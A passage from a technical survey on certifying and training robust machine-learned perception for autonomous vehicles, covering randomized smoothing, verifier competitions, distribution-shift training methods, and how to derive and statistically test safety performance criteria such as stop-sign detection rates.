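The formula comes from the case of a flat decision boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies land on the correct side, the original image is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary, and moving it to the boundary makes the vote a tie. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that, for the same 90%, no other shape of boundary allows a smaller move to cause a tie.

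Nobody can calculate the winning probability of a large network exactly, so engineers estimate it by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to pick the class and 10,000 more to find a lower limit on its probability, with an error level of 0.001. If the lower limit is under 0.5, the classifier abstains. Even when all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.9993, which caps the radius at 0.80 for $\sigma=0.25$. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap to about 0.95. Adding noise raises the cap faster than adding copies, but makes the images harder to recognise.

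The guarantee is therefore statistical. Each certificate has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of claiming too large a radius. A car that certified ten images a second would produce 36,000 certificates an hour, of which up to 36 on average could be false. A safety engineer would have to account for these, even though a false certificate does not in itself mean an accident. Computing is a bigger obstacle, because the car would have to run the network 100,000 times a second. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number of noisy copies in the tens or hundreds of thousands per input. It still describes smoothing as the leading method of certification, because smoothing works on networks of any size and design.

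### What today's verifiers can handle

Proving the robustness of a network without a built-in Lipschitz limit or a vote depends on what the verifier can handle. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe tested 13 verifiers, mostly with a time limit of a few minutes or less per problem. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million, but some of its problems let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers had to be shrunk to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the object detector was a simplified version of YOLO that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

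SMIRK's detector, with 7.5 million parameters, is not hopelessly large by these standards, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The number of units the verifier has to split matters more, and certified training reduces it. Even so, the winning verifier left 5% of 60,000 problems on six networks trained for certification undecided after 1,000 seconds per problem. On a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it left 14% undecided. The wider network was more accurate than the standard one on unaltered images (85.4% against 83.5%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). Nobody knows which of the two is more robust, because so many cases remain undecided.

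Verification also takes longer than training. On one graphics processor, De Palma's CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 took about four and a half hours to train and an estimated 30 hours to verify. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds hardly affected which CIFAR-10 networks ranked best. They want the field to aim for networks that take little computation to verify.

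The reliability of a proof depends on the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner was one of the eight, with one such answer and more than 3,000 problems solved. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the real network rounds, so an answer very close to the limit can change with the hardware. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

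### Whether the proved property is the one safety needs

A certificate proves that the network's answer stays the same near one image, but not that the answer is right. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which is possible because the test images have labels. Images from the road have no labels, so a network can mistake a construction worker for a lamp post and still be provably stable. The certified region also covers only tiny changes to the pixels, so the objection to adversarial training for cameras applies here too. The objection is weaker for ACAS Xu, where small changes to the inputs represent sensor error.

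For cameras, the best reply is to prove robustness to changes that weather and optics actually cause. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, described haze with a single number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Each pixel $x$ becomes

$$x'=(1-\epsilon)\,x+\epsilon\,C$$

where $C$ is the colour of the haze. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the picture is half haze, and at 1 nothing else is left. Individual pixels may change enormously, but they all change together, so the verifier has one unknown instead of thousands. Paterson and colleagues wrote similar formulas for contrast and blur, and tested six classifiers of German speed-limit signs. The most accurate one in clear images lost its lead once $\epsilon$ exceeded about 0.7.

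They carried out formal proofs only for haze, using the two smallest networks, 1A and 1B, and 30 images of one sign. The results show that an engineer who chose between the networks by ordinary certified robustness, which is measured by the change tolerated per pixel, could pick the worse one for a foggy road. For one image, network 1A tolerated a change of only 0.002 per pixel, compared with 0.006 for 1B, yet it withstood more haze (0.623 against 0.525). For another, the two had the same pixel limit, but 1A withstood twice as much haze.

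In all 30 cases, however, the proof gave the same haze limit as a simple search over values of $\epsilon$. The proof adds little when there is only one unknown, because trying many values is nearly as conclusive. It would add more when several changes like haze combine, but it is also harder to produce in those cases.

Camera movement is harder to handle. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, a camera shifts or turns in a room, typically by at most a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. The problems give each pixel its own range of values over the movement, which ignores that the pixels change together. Smoothing handles such changes better because engineers can add the noise to the angle instead of the pixels. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees and a winning probability of 0.99, the formula gives a radius of 23 degrees, less an allowance for the errors that rotating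 a digital image introduces. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) continues this line of work.

Certified training may also help with input changes that nobody specified in advance, but the evidence is mixed. Mao and colleagues tested their digit classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption that were absent from training. Certified training greatly improved accuracy on some kinds and greatly reduced it on others, including changes in brightness.

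DeepCert's formula also assumes that haze is equally thick everywhere in the picture. Real fog hides a pedestrian at 50 metres far more than one at 10, so someone has to check the formula against photographs taken in fog before relying on such a proof.

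## Training for changed operating conditions

Many researchers blame most failures of machine-learned components on distribution shifts, such as fog, rain, new places, worn sensors and rare groups of people, rather than on tiny worst-case perturbations. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) cites driving systems that struggled in unfamiliar light and weather, and medical systems that worked in one hospital but not in others. These examples show that shifts cause failures, but not what share of failures they cause. The proposed remedies are to train on more varied data or to change how training averages over the data.

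### Altering the training images

Data augmentation randomly changes training images, such as by blurring, dimming or cropping them, and keeps their labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as "feature removal", because a network trained on images of the same pedestrian in bright and dim light learns to ignore brightness. Augmentation assumes that the change does not alter the correct label and resembles something the component will meet in use.

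Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, tested augmentation on a model that plans a car's path from camera images. They trained the planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and half-brightness images. The NAVSIM benchmark scores each four-second plan from 0 to 100, using recorded scenes in which other road users do not react. With this training, the average loss of points under blur and dimming fell from 2.20 to 0.38, and the score on clean images stayed the same.

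They then tried motion blur, heavy image compression and noise, none of which the planner had trained on. In the training run they analysed, augmentation reduced the average loss by 0.61 points, almost entirely because the planner coped better with motion blur, which resembles the blur in training. When the planner trained on dimmed images but not blurred ones, its loss under blur was 1.96 points higher than when it trained on both. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) had reported the same pattern in image classification, where augmentation worked well on corruptions that resembled it and much less well on others.

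Reinforcement learning, which often follows training on recorded driving, also reduced the robustness that augmentation had produced. For their final planner, Fu and colleagues therefore trained a larger vision-language model on corrupted images before reinforcement learning. Compared with the best earlier planner, this planner lost 72% fewer points under blur and dimming and 33% fewer under the three unfamiliar corruptions, and it scored slightly higher on clean images (91.27 against 90.91).

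### Randomised simulators and synthetic rare cases

Augmentation can change an image only after the camera has taken it (*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, 2020), but a simulator can change the scene itself. In domain randomisation, engineers vary a simulator's textures, lighting and camera positions so widely that the network may treat the real world as one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a robot's object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, 2017).

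*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) divides the scene into relevant properties $x$, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones $e$, such as its texture. With $o(x,e)$ for the resulting image, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(o(x,e)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Training teaches the network to ignore the operating condition $e$, which is right only if $e$ has no effect on the correct answer $y$. Rain doesn't affect whether a pedestrian is present, so a detector should ignore it. But a wet road lengthens the stopping distance, so a controller that learned to ignore rain would brake too late.

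The range of random variation must also include real-world conditions. If real glare is stronger than any glare in the simulator, randomising textures will not help. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes how engineers first calibrate the simulator against the physical system so that its randomised versions cover real-world variability.

Simulators and image editors can also produce synthetic examples of rare cases. SMIRK's developers, for instance, could easily have added construction workers to their simulated training scenes. Training on these examples assumes that they share the features a network can use to recognise real cases.

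Training on synthetic cases can greatly raise a network's accuracy on similar cases, but it may not make the network robust. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs in six unusual ways, for example by covering them with stickers or rebuilding them as mosaics of smaller pictures. Fine-tuning a large network on 336,000 images with the same distortions raised its accuracy from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics, while accuracy on undistorted images fell by only 0.6 points. They don't recommend this as a way to make networks robust, because the network probably learned cues specific to the distortions. A detector trained on synthetic construction workers might similarly learn to recognize the way one simulator draws a reflective vest.

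### Changing the average

Rare cases have little effect on an average loss. Suppose that 95% of pedestrians wear ordinary clothes and 5% wear work clothes, and that a detector misses 2% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one. Its average miss rate is

$$0.95\times2\%+0.05\times40\%=3.9\%$$

Another detector misses 4% and 10%, for an average of 4.3%. Judged by the average, it is the worse of the two.

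Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) reverses that choice. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the average loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. By this measure, the detectors score 40% and 10%. Unlike weights fixed in advance according to harm, the emphasis moves during training to whichever group is currently worst. The result also limits the average loss under any other mixture of the same groups, for instance on a road where half the pedestrians are construction workers.

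Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. If nobody recorded what the pedestrians were wearing, engineers can minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) gives a form suited to training. With $\alpha$ for the worst share, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{t}\;\Big[\,t+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\;\ell_i-t)\Big]$$

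The best $t$ is the loss that separates the worst cases from the rest. If the losses are 4, 2, 1 and 1 and only the worst half of the cases counts, $t=2$ gives $2+\tfrac12\times2=3$, the mean of the worst two.

*Just Train Twice* (2021) explains why this can protect groups that nobody has identified. If $\alpha$ is close to the smallest group's share of the data, CVaR is an upper bound on the worst group's loss, but the bound can be loose. The detector with the 3.9% average miss rate misses 39 of 1,000 pedestrians. The worst 5% of cases are those 39 plus 11 that it detects, so its CVaR is 78%, although its worst group has a miss rate of 40%.

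Counting misses this way even favours the wrong detector, because the better one misses 43 pedestrians and has a CVaR of 86%. CVaR can favour the better detector only with a graded loss such as cross-entropy, and only if the misses of pedestrians in work clothes are the more confident ones.

Wrong labels cause another difficulty because they also produce high losses, so training on the worst cases would concentrate on mislabelled examples. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, discarded 12% of one standard image collection because so many labels in that part were wrong. Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, developed algorithms that work from small batches and are 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods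 that process all the data at every step.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on two image tasks with misleading clues. In one, networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The birds usually appeared against a matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the other, networks had to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, fewer than 1% of whom were blond men. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

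| How training was limited | Birds, ordinary loss | Birds, group DRO | Hair colour, ordinary loss | Hair colour, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopping early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference to hair-colour classification. As in Byrd and Lipton's experiments with importance weights, the network fitted nearly every training image, so even the worst group had almost no loss left to reduce. When a strong penalty or early stopping prevented a perfect fit, the network made some errors, and group DRO controlled which groups they fell in. Average accuracy was at most about three percentage points lower than with an ordinary loss under the same limits.

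Even so, accuracy for waterbirds on land can be much lower in testing than in training. With the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for this group, the smallest in the bird task with 56 images, and 1.0 point for the largest group, which had thousands. Changing how the loss is averaged cannot make up for having so few images.

### Looking for stable clues

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argued that reweighting the average error across training environments does not remove misleading clues. They imagined a network that learns to recognise cows from photographs taken mostly in green pastures, then fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, grass remains a useful clue however the two countries are weighted. They showed that, under fairly general conditions, minimising the worst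 environment's error amounts to minimising a weighted average of this kind.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the fact that the clue's strength varies. It looks for features $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

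$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. If $\Phi$ includes the grass, the best classifier for the second country relies on it more than the best classifier for the first, so no single $w$ satisfies the constraint. With only the animal's shape in $\Phi$, the same classifier should be best in both countries.

Solving this exactly is very hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. They multiply the network's output by a number fixed at 1 and penalise the squared slope of each environment's loss with respect to that number. The penalty is zero when slightly scaling the output up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment.

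Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that IRM often fails even with unlimited data. In their linear model, IRM is guaranteed to find the stable features only if there are more training environments than features that vary with the environment. A road scene has many such features, and a manufacturer may have data from only a few dozen cities. For nonlinear models, they constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRM penalty and looks almost ideal in training. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like an ordinary network, and if the misleading correlation it relies on reverses there, its accuracy is close to zero.

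### Ensembles and weight averaging

A simpler approach combines several networks without identifying any clues. An ensemble averages the outputs of $K$ networks, while weight averaging averages their parameters to produce one network:

$$\text{ensemble: }\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_{\theta_k}(x)\qquad\qquad\text{weight averaging: }\;f_{\bar\theta}(x),\quad\bar\theta=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k$$

An ensemble of $K$ models helps if its members make different mistakes, but it needs $K$ times as much computing at inference as a single model. Weight averaging needs no extra computing at inference because it averages several sets of parameters into one model. These sets often come from successive points in a single training run. Their average tends to lie in a flat region, where small parameter changes barely affect the loss. Supporters of weight averaging argue that the loss then also rises less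 when the data change.

In Teterwak and colleagues' tests on five image collections, ordinary training reached 65.5% accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. Averaging the model's weights during training raised accuracy substantially and added little computing. SWAD, which uses validation data to decide when to start and stop averaging, reached 72.2%, and MPA, which starts averaging after a set number of steps, reached 73.6%.

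### Whether special methods beat ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of training methods for unfamiliar conditions and tested them in incompatible ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods, including ordinary training, on seven image collections. In each test they held back one domain, such as photographs from one location or sketches, and trained on the others. They tried the same number of settings for each method and trained 45,900 networks in all.

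Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best method was CORAL at 67.2%, which matches the statistics of a network's features across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed the strong result for ordinary training to a larger network, careful tuning and good augmentation, and noted that other methods might improve with similar care.

One of their tests, on digits whose colour is a misleading clue, suggests why IRM disappointed. When the researchers chose the settings using images from the held-back domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used images from the training domains instead, both scored about 52%. IRM can therefore work on the problem it was designed for, but an engineer who doesn't yet have data from the new conditions may be unable to find the right settings.

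Later researchers offered different explanations. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) argued that results depend mainly on the balance between training error and model complexity. It recommended ordinary training with regularisation, tuned by holding out one training domain at a time. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) blamed the penalties in specialised methods for raising ordinary training error. It proposed minimising the penalty only among models whose ordinary training error is already as low as possible.

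Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound, training 7,402 networks. They call the gains over ordinary training marginal. That description fits sentiment recognition, where the best method scored 66.6% against 65.6% for ordinary training, but it fits less well for recognising actions in unfamiliar kitchens (68.1% against 63.0% with three kinds of input) and faults in electric motors under changed operating conditions (78.2% against 69.9%).

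The motor results matter most for safety engineering. Training on data from the new operating condition gave 99.9%, and the best specialised method closed less than a third of the gap to that result. MBCD led several of the kitchen tests but came last on motors, below ordinary training, so an engineer can't choose a method by its record on another task.

### What large-scale pretraining changed

Engineers now rarely train a vision network from scratch. They often fine-tune a model such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from hundreds of millions of web examples. CLIP did far better than earlier models on sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar kinds of image, so many researchers credited it with general robustness.

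*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested how much CLIP's robustness to new conditions depends on its training data. One CLIP model was trained on 57 million natural photographs and another on 57 million random web images, which included drawings and paintings. On tests containing only drawings, paintings and similar pictures, the first model scored 17.8% and the second 39.6%. On natural photographs, the first model did slightly better. Replacing 13 million of its training photographs with artwork raised its score on artwork to 40.8%. This is strong evidence that much of CLIP's robustness comes from having already seen the supposedly new conditions in training.

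But familiarity does not fully explain this robustness. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that a model trained on varied enough kinds of images could classify sketches and clip art well without having seen any, though not as well as a model that had seen some. Li and colleagues tested 58 models on distortions chosen to be rare on the web, and the best model still matched or beat the best of 19 people on most of the distortions. The models and people often made different mistakes, so human intuition is a poor guide to which distortions will cause a model to fail.

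Pretraining also affects conclusions about specialised methods. In Teterwak and colleagues' tests, a pretrained model scored 71.5% without fine-tuning, six points more than after ordinary fine-tuning, which had damaged some of what the model had learned in pretraining. CLIPood, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original, reached 78.1%. It scored 84.7% on images that the pretrained model already associated strongly with the correct label, but only 57.1% on the others. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, it scored 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for a model trained on images from those places.

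### Benchmarks after the web

Pretraining on web images has also made robustness benchmarks less informative. The best-known corruption benchmark, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise, weather effects and compression to photographs. Web images already contain all of these, so a high score no longer shows that a model can handle something new. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about test collections of sketches and paintings. Engineers cannot rely on model size either, because *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that the robustness of vision-language models does not simply increase with the number of parameters.

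Fu and colleagues compared 11 driving planners on clean images and in artificial snow, and the order of the two planners reversed in 17 of the 55 pairs. A manufacturer that chose a planner by its clean score could easily pick the wrong one for snow. AutoVLA scored 89.5 on clean images, within two points of the best planner, but lost an average of 7.2 points under blur and dimming.

Average results can again improve while results for the people most at risk get worse. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a method for making laser-based detectors more robust on data with six kinds of corruption. On KITTI, average precision rose from 62.2 to 67.1 for one detector and from 61.0 to 64.4 for another. On a second dataset, one detector's pedestrian score fell from 4.2 to 3.9, a level at which it hardly finds pedestrians.

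*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) simulates worn or dirty cameras by applying 12 kinds of degradation, each at five levels of severity, to ten real driving clips. Engineers can use the resulting 600 clips to find the point at which a detector starts to fail. However, the ten original clips cover few roads, and the degradations are computer-generated.

### Changes that nobody anticipated

All these methods work only if the training covers the kind of change that later occurs. Group DRO trained on dry and rainy scenes protects against any mixture of the two, but not against snow. CVaR has the same limit, since it only gives more weight to the hardest training images. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that IRM needs training environments that roughly cover the possible ones. A pretrained model depends on what its web training data happens to include.

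Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that every such method assumes something will stay the same, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance. An engineer can make it more plausible by stating the range of conditions the component must handle and collecting data from across that range. Testing also depends on anticipating those conditions. SMIRK's developers discovered the problem with the construction worker only because the verification test included one.

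## Deriving performance criteria from hazards

SMIRK's component passed its verification test because the 7% limit on misses applied to all near pedestrians as a single group, roughly 91,000 in the test. If a third of them were construction workers, the component missed about 8.5% of those workers and would have failed a 7% limit set for them alone.

Many safety engineers conclude that the performance criterion matters more than the loss function because it determines which trained model goes into the car. If a poor loss produces a dangerous model, a sound criterion will reject it and the team will have to train again. With a poor criterion, a dangerous model can pass whatever loss was used to train it. A criterion can only reject models, though, so a team whose candidates all fail still needs better training or data.

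### From a missed stop sign to a number

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the derivation for a detector of stop signs. They follow AMLAS, the York method that SMIRK's developers also used, which starts from the safety requirements of the whole system. The hazard here is a car that enters a junction without stopping. The derivation goes roughly as follows:

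1. Decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, for example by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. Divide by the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles. This gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign.
3. Work out in how many camera frames the detector must report a sign before the car responds. The camera takes many pictures of each sign, so the decision software has several chances.
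4. Work out how far away the detection must happen, given the car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road.

For their example, Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. It must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, since a car that stops for nothing may be hit from behind. It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a sign in the wrong place may seem to apply to the wrong road.

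They do not give the calculations behind these numbers, but some are easy to check. A car travelling at 50 miles per hour that starts braking 80 metres before the sign must decelerate steadily at about 3.1 metres per second squared to stop there, which is firm but not an emergency stop. At 70 miles per hour the figure is 6.1, so 80 metres is too short for comfortable braking on a fast road. The 1% limit on false reports looks generous, because at ten frames per second a detector just within it could report a non-existent sign 360 times an hour. That is tolerable only if the decision software ignores isolated reports, so the limit is hard to assess without a description of that software.

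The level of acceptable risk has to come from outside the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists three sources: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the judgement of people who know the setting. A backup can justify a looser requirement. In cancer screening, for example, the permitted rates of true and false positives should depend on how well human experts perform and how closely a clinician checks the system's output.

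The list of hazards can also be incomplete. When a team applied AMLAS to a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, clinical use revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could classify a case correctly and still mark too little of the tissue. Such a case would meet a criterion based only on correct classification.

### Whether 0.90 is the right test

The next step is to turn the requirements into criteria for a model. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision as the measure for stop signs because it combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the bounding boxes. The model must score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

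This step loses much of what the derivation achieved. With $P_n$ and $R_n$ for the precision and recall at the $n$th confidence threshold, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, write average precision as

$$AP=\sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Suppose a test contains 1,000 frames with a stop sign within 80 metres and 20,000 frames without one. Detector C finds 920 of the signs, makes no false reports, and gives the other 80 signs no score. Detector D finds all 1,000 but makes 136 false reports, spread evenly over its confidence levels.

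| | Required | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a sign in which the detector finds it | at least 95% | 92% | 100% |
| Sign-free frames with a false report | under 1% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Average precision | at least 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

C passes the average precision test although it misses too many signs, and D meets both original requirements but fails the test.

Raising the limit to 0.95 would exclude C, because average precision cannot exceed the highest recall a detector reaches. It would also exclude D. A detector that scores 0.95 could still miss too many signs in use, because the score covers every confidence threshold and the car uses only one.

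Average precision is also a poor test of the position requirement, because it scores position by intersection over union, which measures overlap in the image instead of distance on the road. Suppose a predicted box is 10% too small in height and width but otherwise well placed. Its overlap score is 0.81, well above the usual threshold of 0.5. If the software estimates distance from the size of the box, it places a sign 40 metres away at 44.4 metres, an error nearly four times the permitted 1.2 metres.

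Paterson and colleagues say that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance, and that a team must justify the 0.90 by showing that a model which reaches it also meets the three requirements. They suggest checking the criteria through expert review or by simulating a system that only just meets them. They also list the definition of precise metrics as an open question. For the stop sign, it is simpler to test the requirements directly by measuring recall within 80 metres and the rate of false reports, both at the threshold the car will use, and position error in metres. SMIRK's developers did something similar.

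### Three misses in a row

A requirement of 95% per frame sounds lax for a safety function. The usual defence is that the car sees each sign many times, so an occasional miss does no harm. If the detector misses 5% of frames, the probability of three misses in a row seems to be

$$0.05\times0.05\times0.05=0.000125$$

or one in 8,000. But this multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent, and consecutive frames show the same sign in the same light, behind the same branch.

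Suppose instead that 95% of signs are easy and the detector misses them in 1% of frames, while the other 5% are faded or partly hidden and it misses them in 81% of frames. The average miss rate is still 5%. The probability of missing a sign in three particular frames is now

$$0.95\times0.01^3+0.05\times0.81^3\approx0.027$$

which is one in 38, more than 200 times as high. In general, if $q$ is the miss rate for a particular sign, the average of $q^3$ is always at least the cube of the average $q$, and the two are equal only when every sign is equally hard.

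In the extreme case, the detector finds 19 out of every 20 signs in every frame where they appear and never finds the twentieth. If all the signs are in view for equally long, it meets the 95% requirement, but the car drives through one junction in twenty without stopping. The second step of the derivation produced the right quantity, a permitted probability of missing any one sign, but the conversion to frames discarded it. A safer criterion would keep this probability, for example by requiring the detector to report all but a stated share of signs in enough frames for the car to stop.

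False reports are correlated too, because an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Three false reports in a row will therefore probably start more often than once every 28 hours, the approximate rate for independent errors at 1% per frame and ten frames per second.

### How much evidence a threshold needs

Even a well-chosen criterion needs enough test data behind it. If a detector really finds only 95% of signs, the probability that it finds $n$ independent signs without a miss is $0.95^n$. This falls below 5% when

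$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx58.4$$

so 59 trials without a miss support the claim of 95% detection at 95% confidence. If the detector misses one sign, the team needs 93 trials, and if it misses two, 124. Stricter claims need far more. With no misses, 99% detection takes 299 trials and 99.9% takes 2,995.

Good detectors will often fail a test that requires them to find all 59 signs. A detector that finds 99% of signs has only a 55% chance of passing, and one that finds 97% has a 17% chance. Repeated attempts also make the test easier to pass. A detector that finds exactly 95% of signs passes about one time in 20, so a team that submitted 14 of them, each tested on 59 new signs, would have an even chance of getting at least one accepted. Reusing the same signs would be worse, because the team could adjust its detectors to them.

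The trials must also be independent, and 59 frames of one sign are closer to one trial than to 59. The signs should be a random sample of those the car will meet, in the conditions in which it will meet them. The stop-sign example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, for a total of 1,728 combinations. Testing 59 signs for each combination would require 101,952 signs. Paterson and colleagues ask for data on every viable combination, which excludes those that cannot occur, but a team will still have very few examples of the rare combinations.

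### A separate estimate for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way of handling such thin evidence. They object to treating every detection as an independent trial with one overall failure rate, which they say is rarely adequate for a machine-learned component. Their method divides the operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps a separate estimate for each. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures in a situation, the estimated success rate and its uncertainty $u$ are

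$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The added 1 and 2 stand for a weak initial assumption that success and failure are equally likely, which fades as data accumulate.

They trained a recent detector on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images, and counted how many people it found in the validation images.

| Situation | People present | Found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
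|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall figure looks very precise but doesn't show how well the detector works in fog. Based on the 22 people in fog, recall there is between about 10% and 44%, so the detector is very likely worse in fog than in clear daylight, unless most of the 22 came from a handful of images and were missed for the same reason. This evidence is strong enough that an engineer could reasonably bar the car from driving in such fog until someone improves the detector, whereas Herd and colleagues treat the foggy case mainly as one that needs more data before anyone relies on it.

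To get one figure for the component, the method weights each estimate by how often its situation occurs. The result for people is again 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure, because it includes uncertainty about rare situations and about how often they arise. An engineer can also use the separate estimates to recalculate the figure for a different place. If fog at dawn or dusk accounted for 10% of encounters and clear daylight for the rest, recall would be about 61%. When the car's situation is uncertain, the method splits each new observation between the likely situations.

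The method shares some weaknesses with the criteria it is meant to improve. Each added condition multiplies the number of situations, so most soon have almost no data. Misses can still cluster within a situation, such as among people in dark clothes at night. Old observations count as much as new ones, even if the component's performance has drifted. Every missed person also counts the same, whether they are two metres from the car or two hundred metres away.

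### Measures that account for danger

That last weakness is what safety-aware measures address. The most developed kind weights each object by its criticality. Ceccarelli and Montecchi calculate three scores for every object: its distance $\kappa_d$, how close it will pass if it and the car both keep their present velocity, $\kappa_r$, and how soon that will happen, $\kappa_t$. Each score falls from 1 to 0 as the quantity approaches a chosen limit, along the same curve that Lyssenko and colleagues later used in their loss. The combined criticality is

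$$\kappa=1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

so one high score is enough to make an object critical. This also means that $\kappa$ rises quickly. An object at 80% of all three limits has scores of only 0.36, but a combined criticality of 0.74. The choice of limits therefore matters a great deal.

Recall and precision then count criticality instead of objects. With $\kappa$ for the value calculated from an object's true position and velocity, and $\kappa'$ for the value calculated from the detector's estimates,

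$$R_S=\frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa'}{\sum_{TP}\kappa+\sum_{FN}\kappa},\qquad P_R=\frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa}{\sum_{TP}\kappa'+\sum_{FP}\kappa'}$$

where both are capped at 1. Ceccarelli and Montecchi call them safety-weighted recall and reliability-weighted precision.

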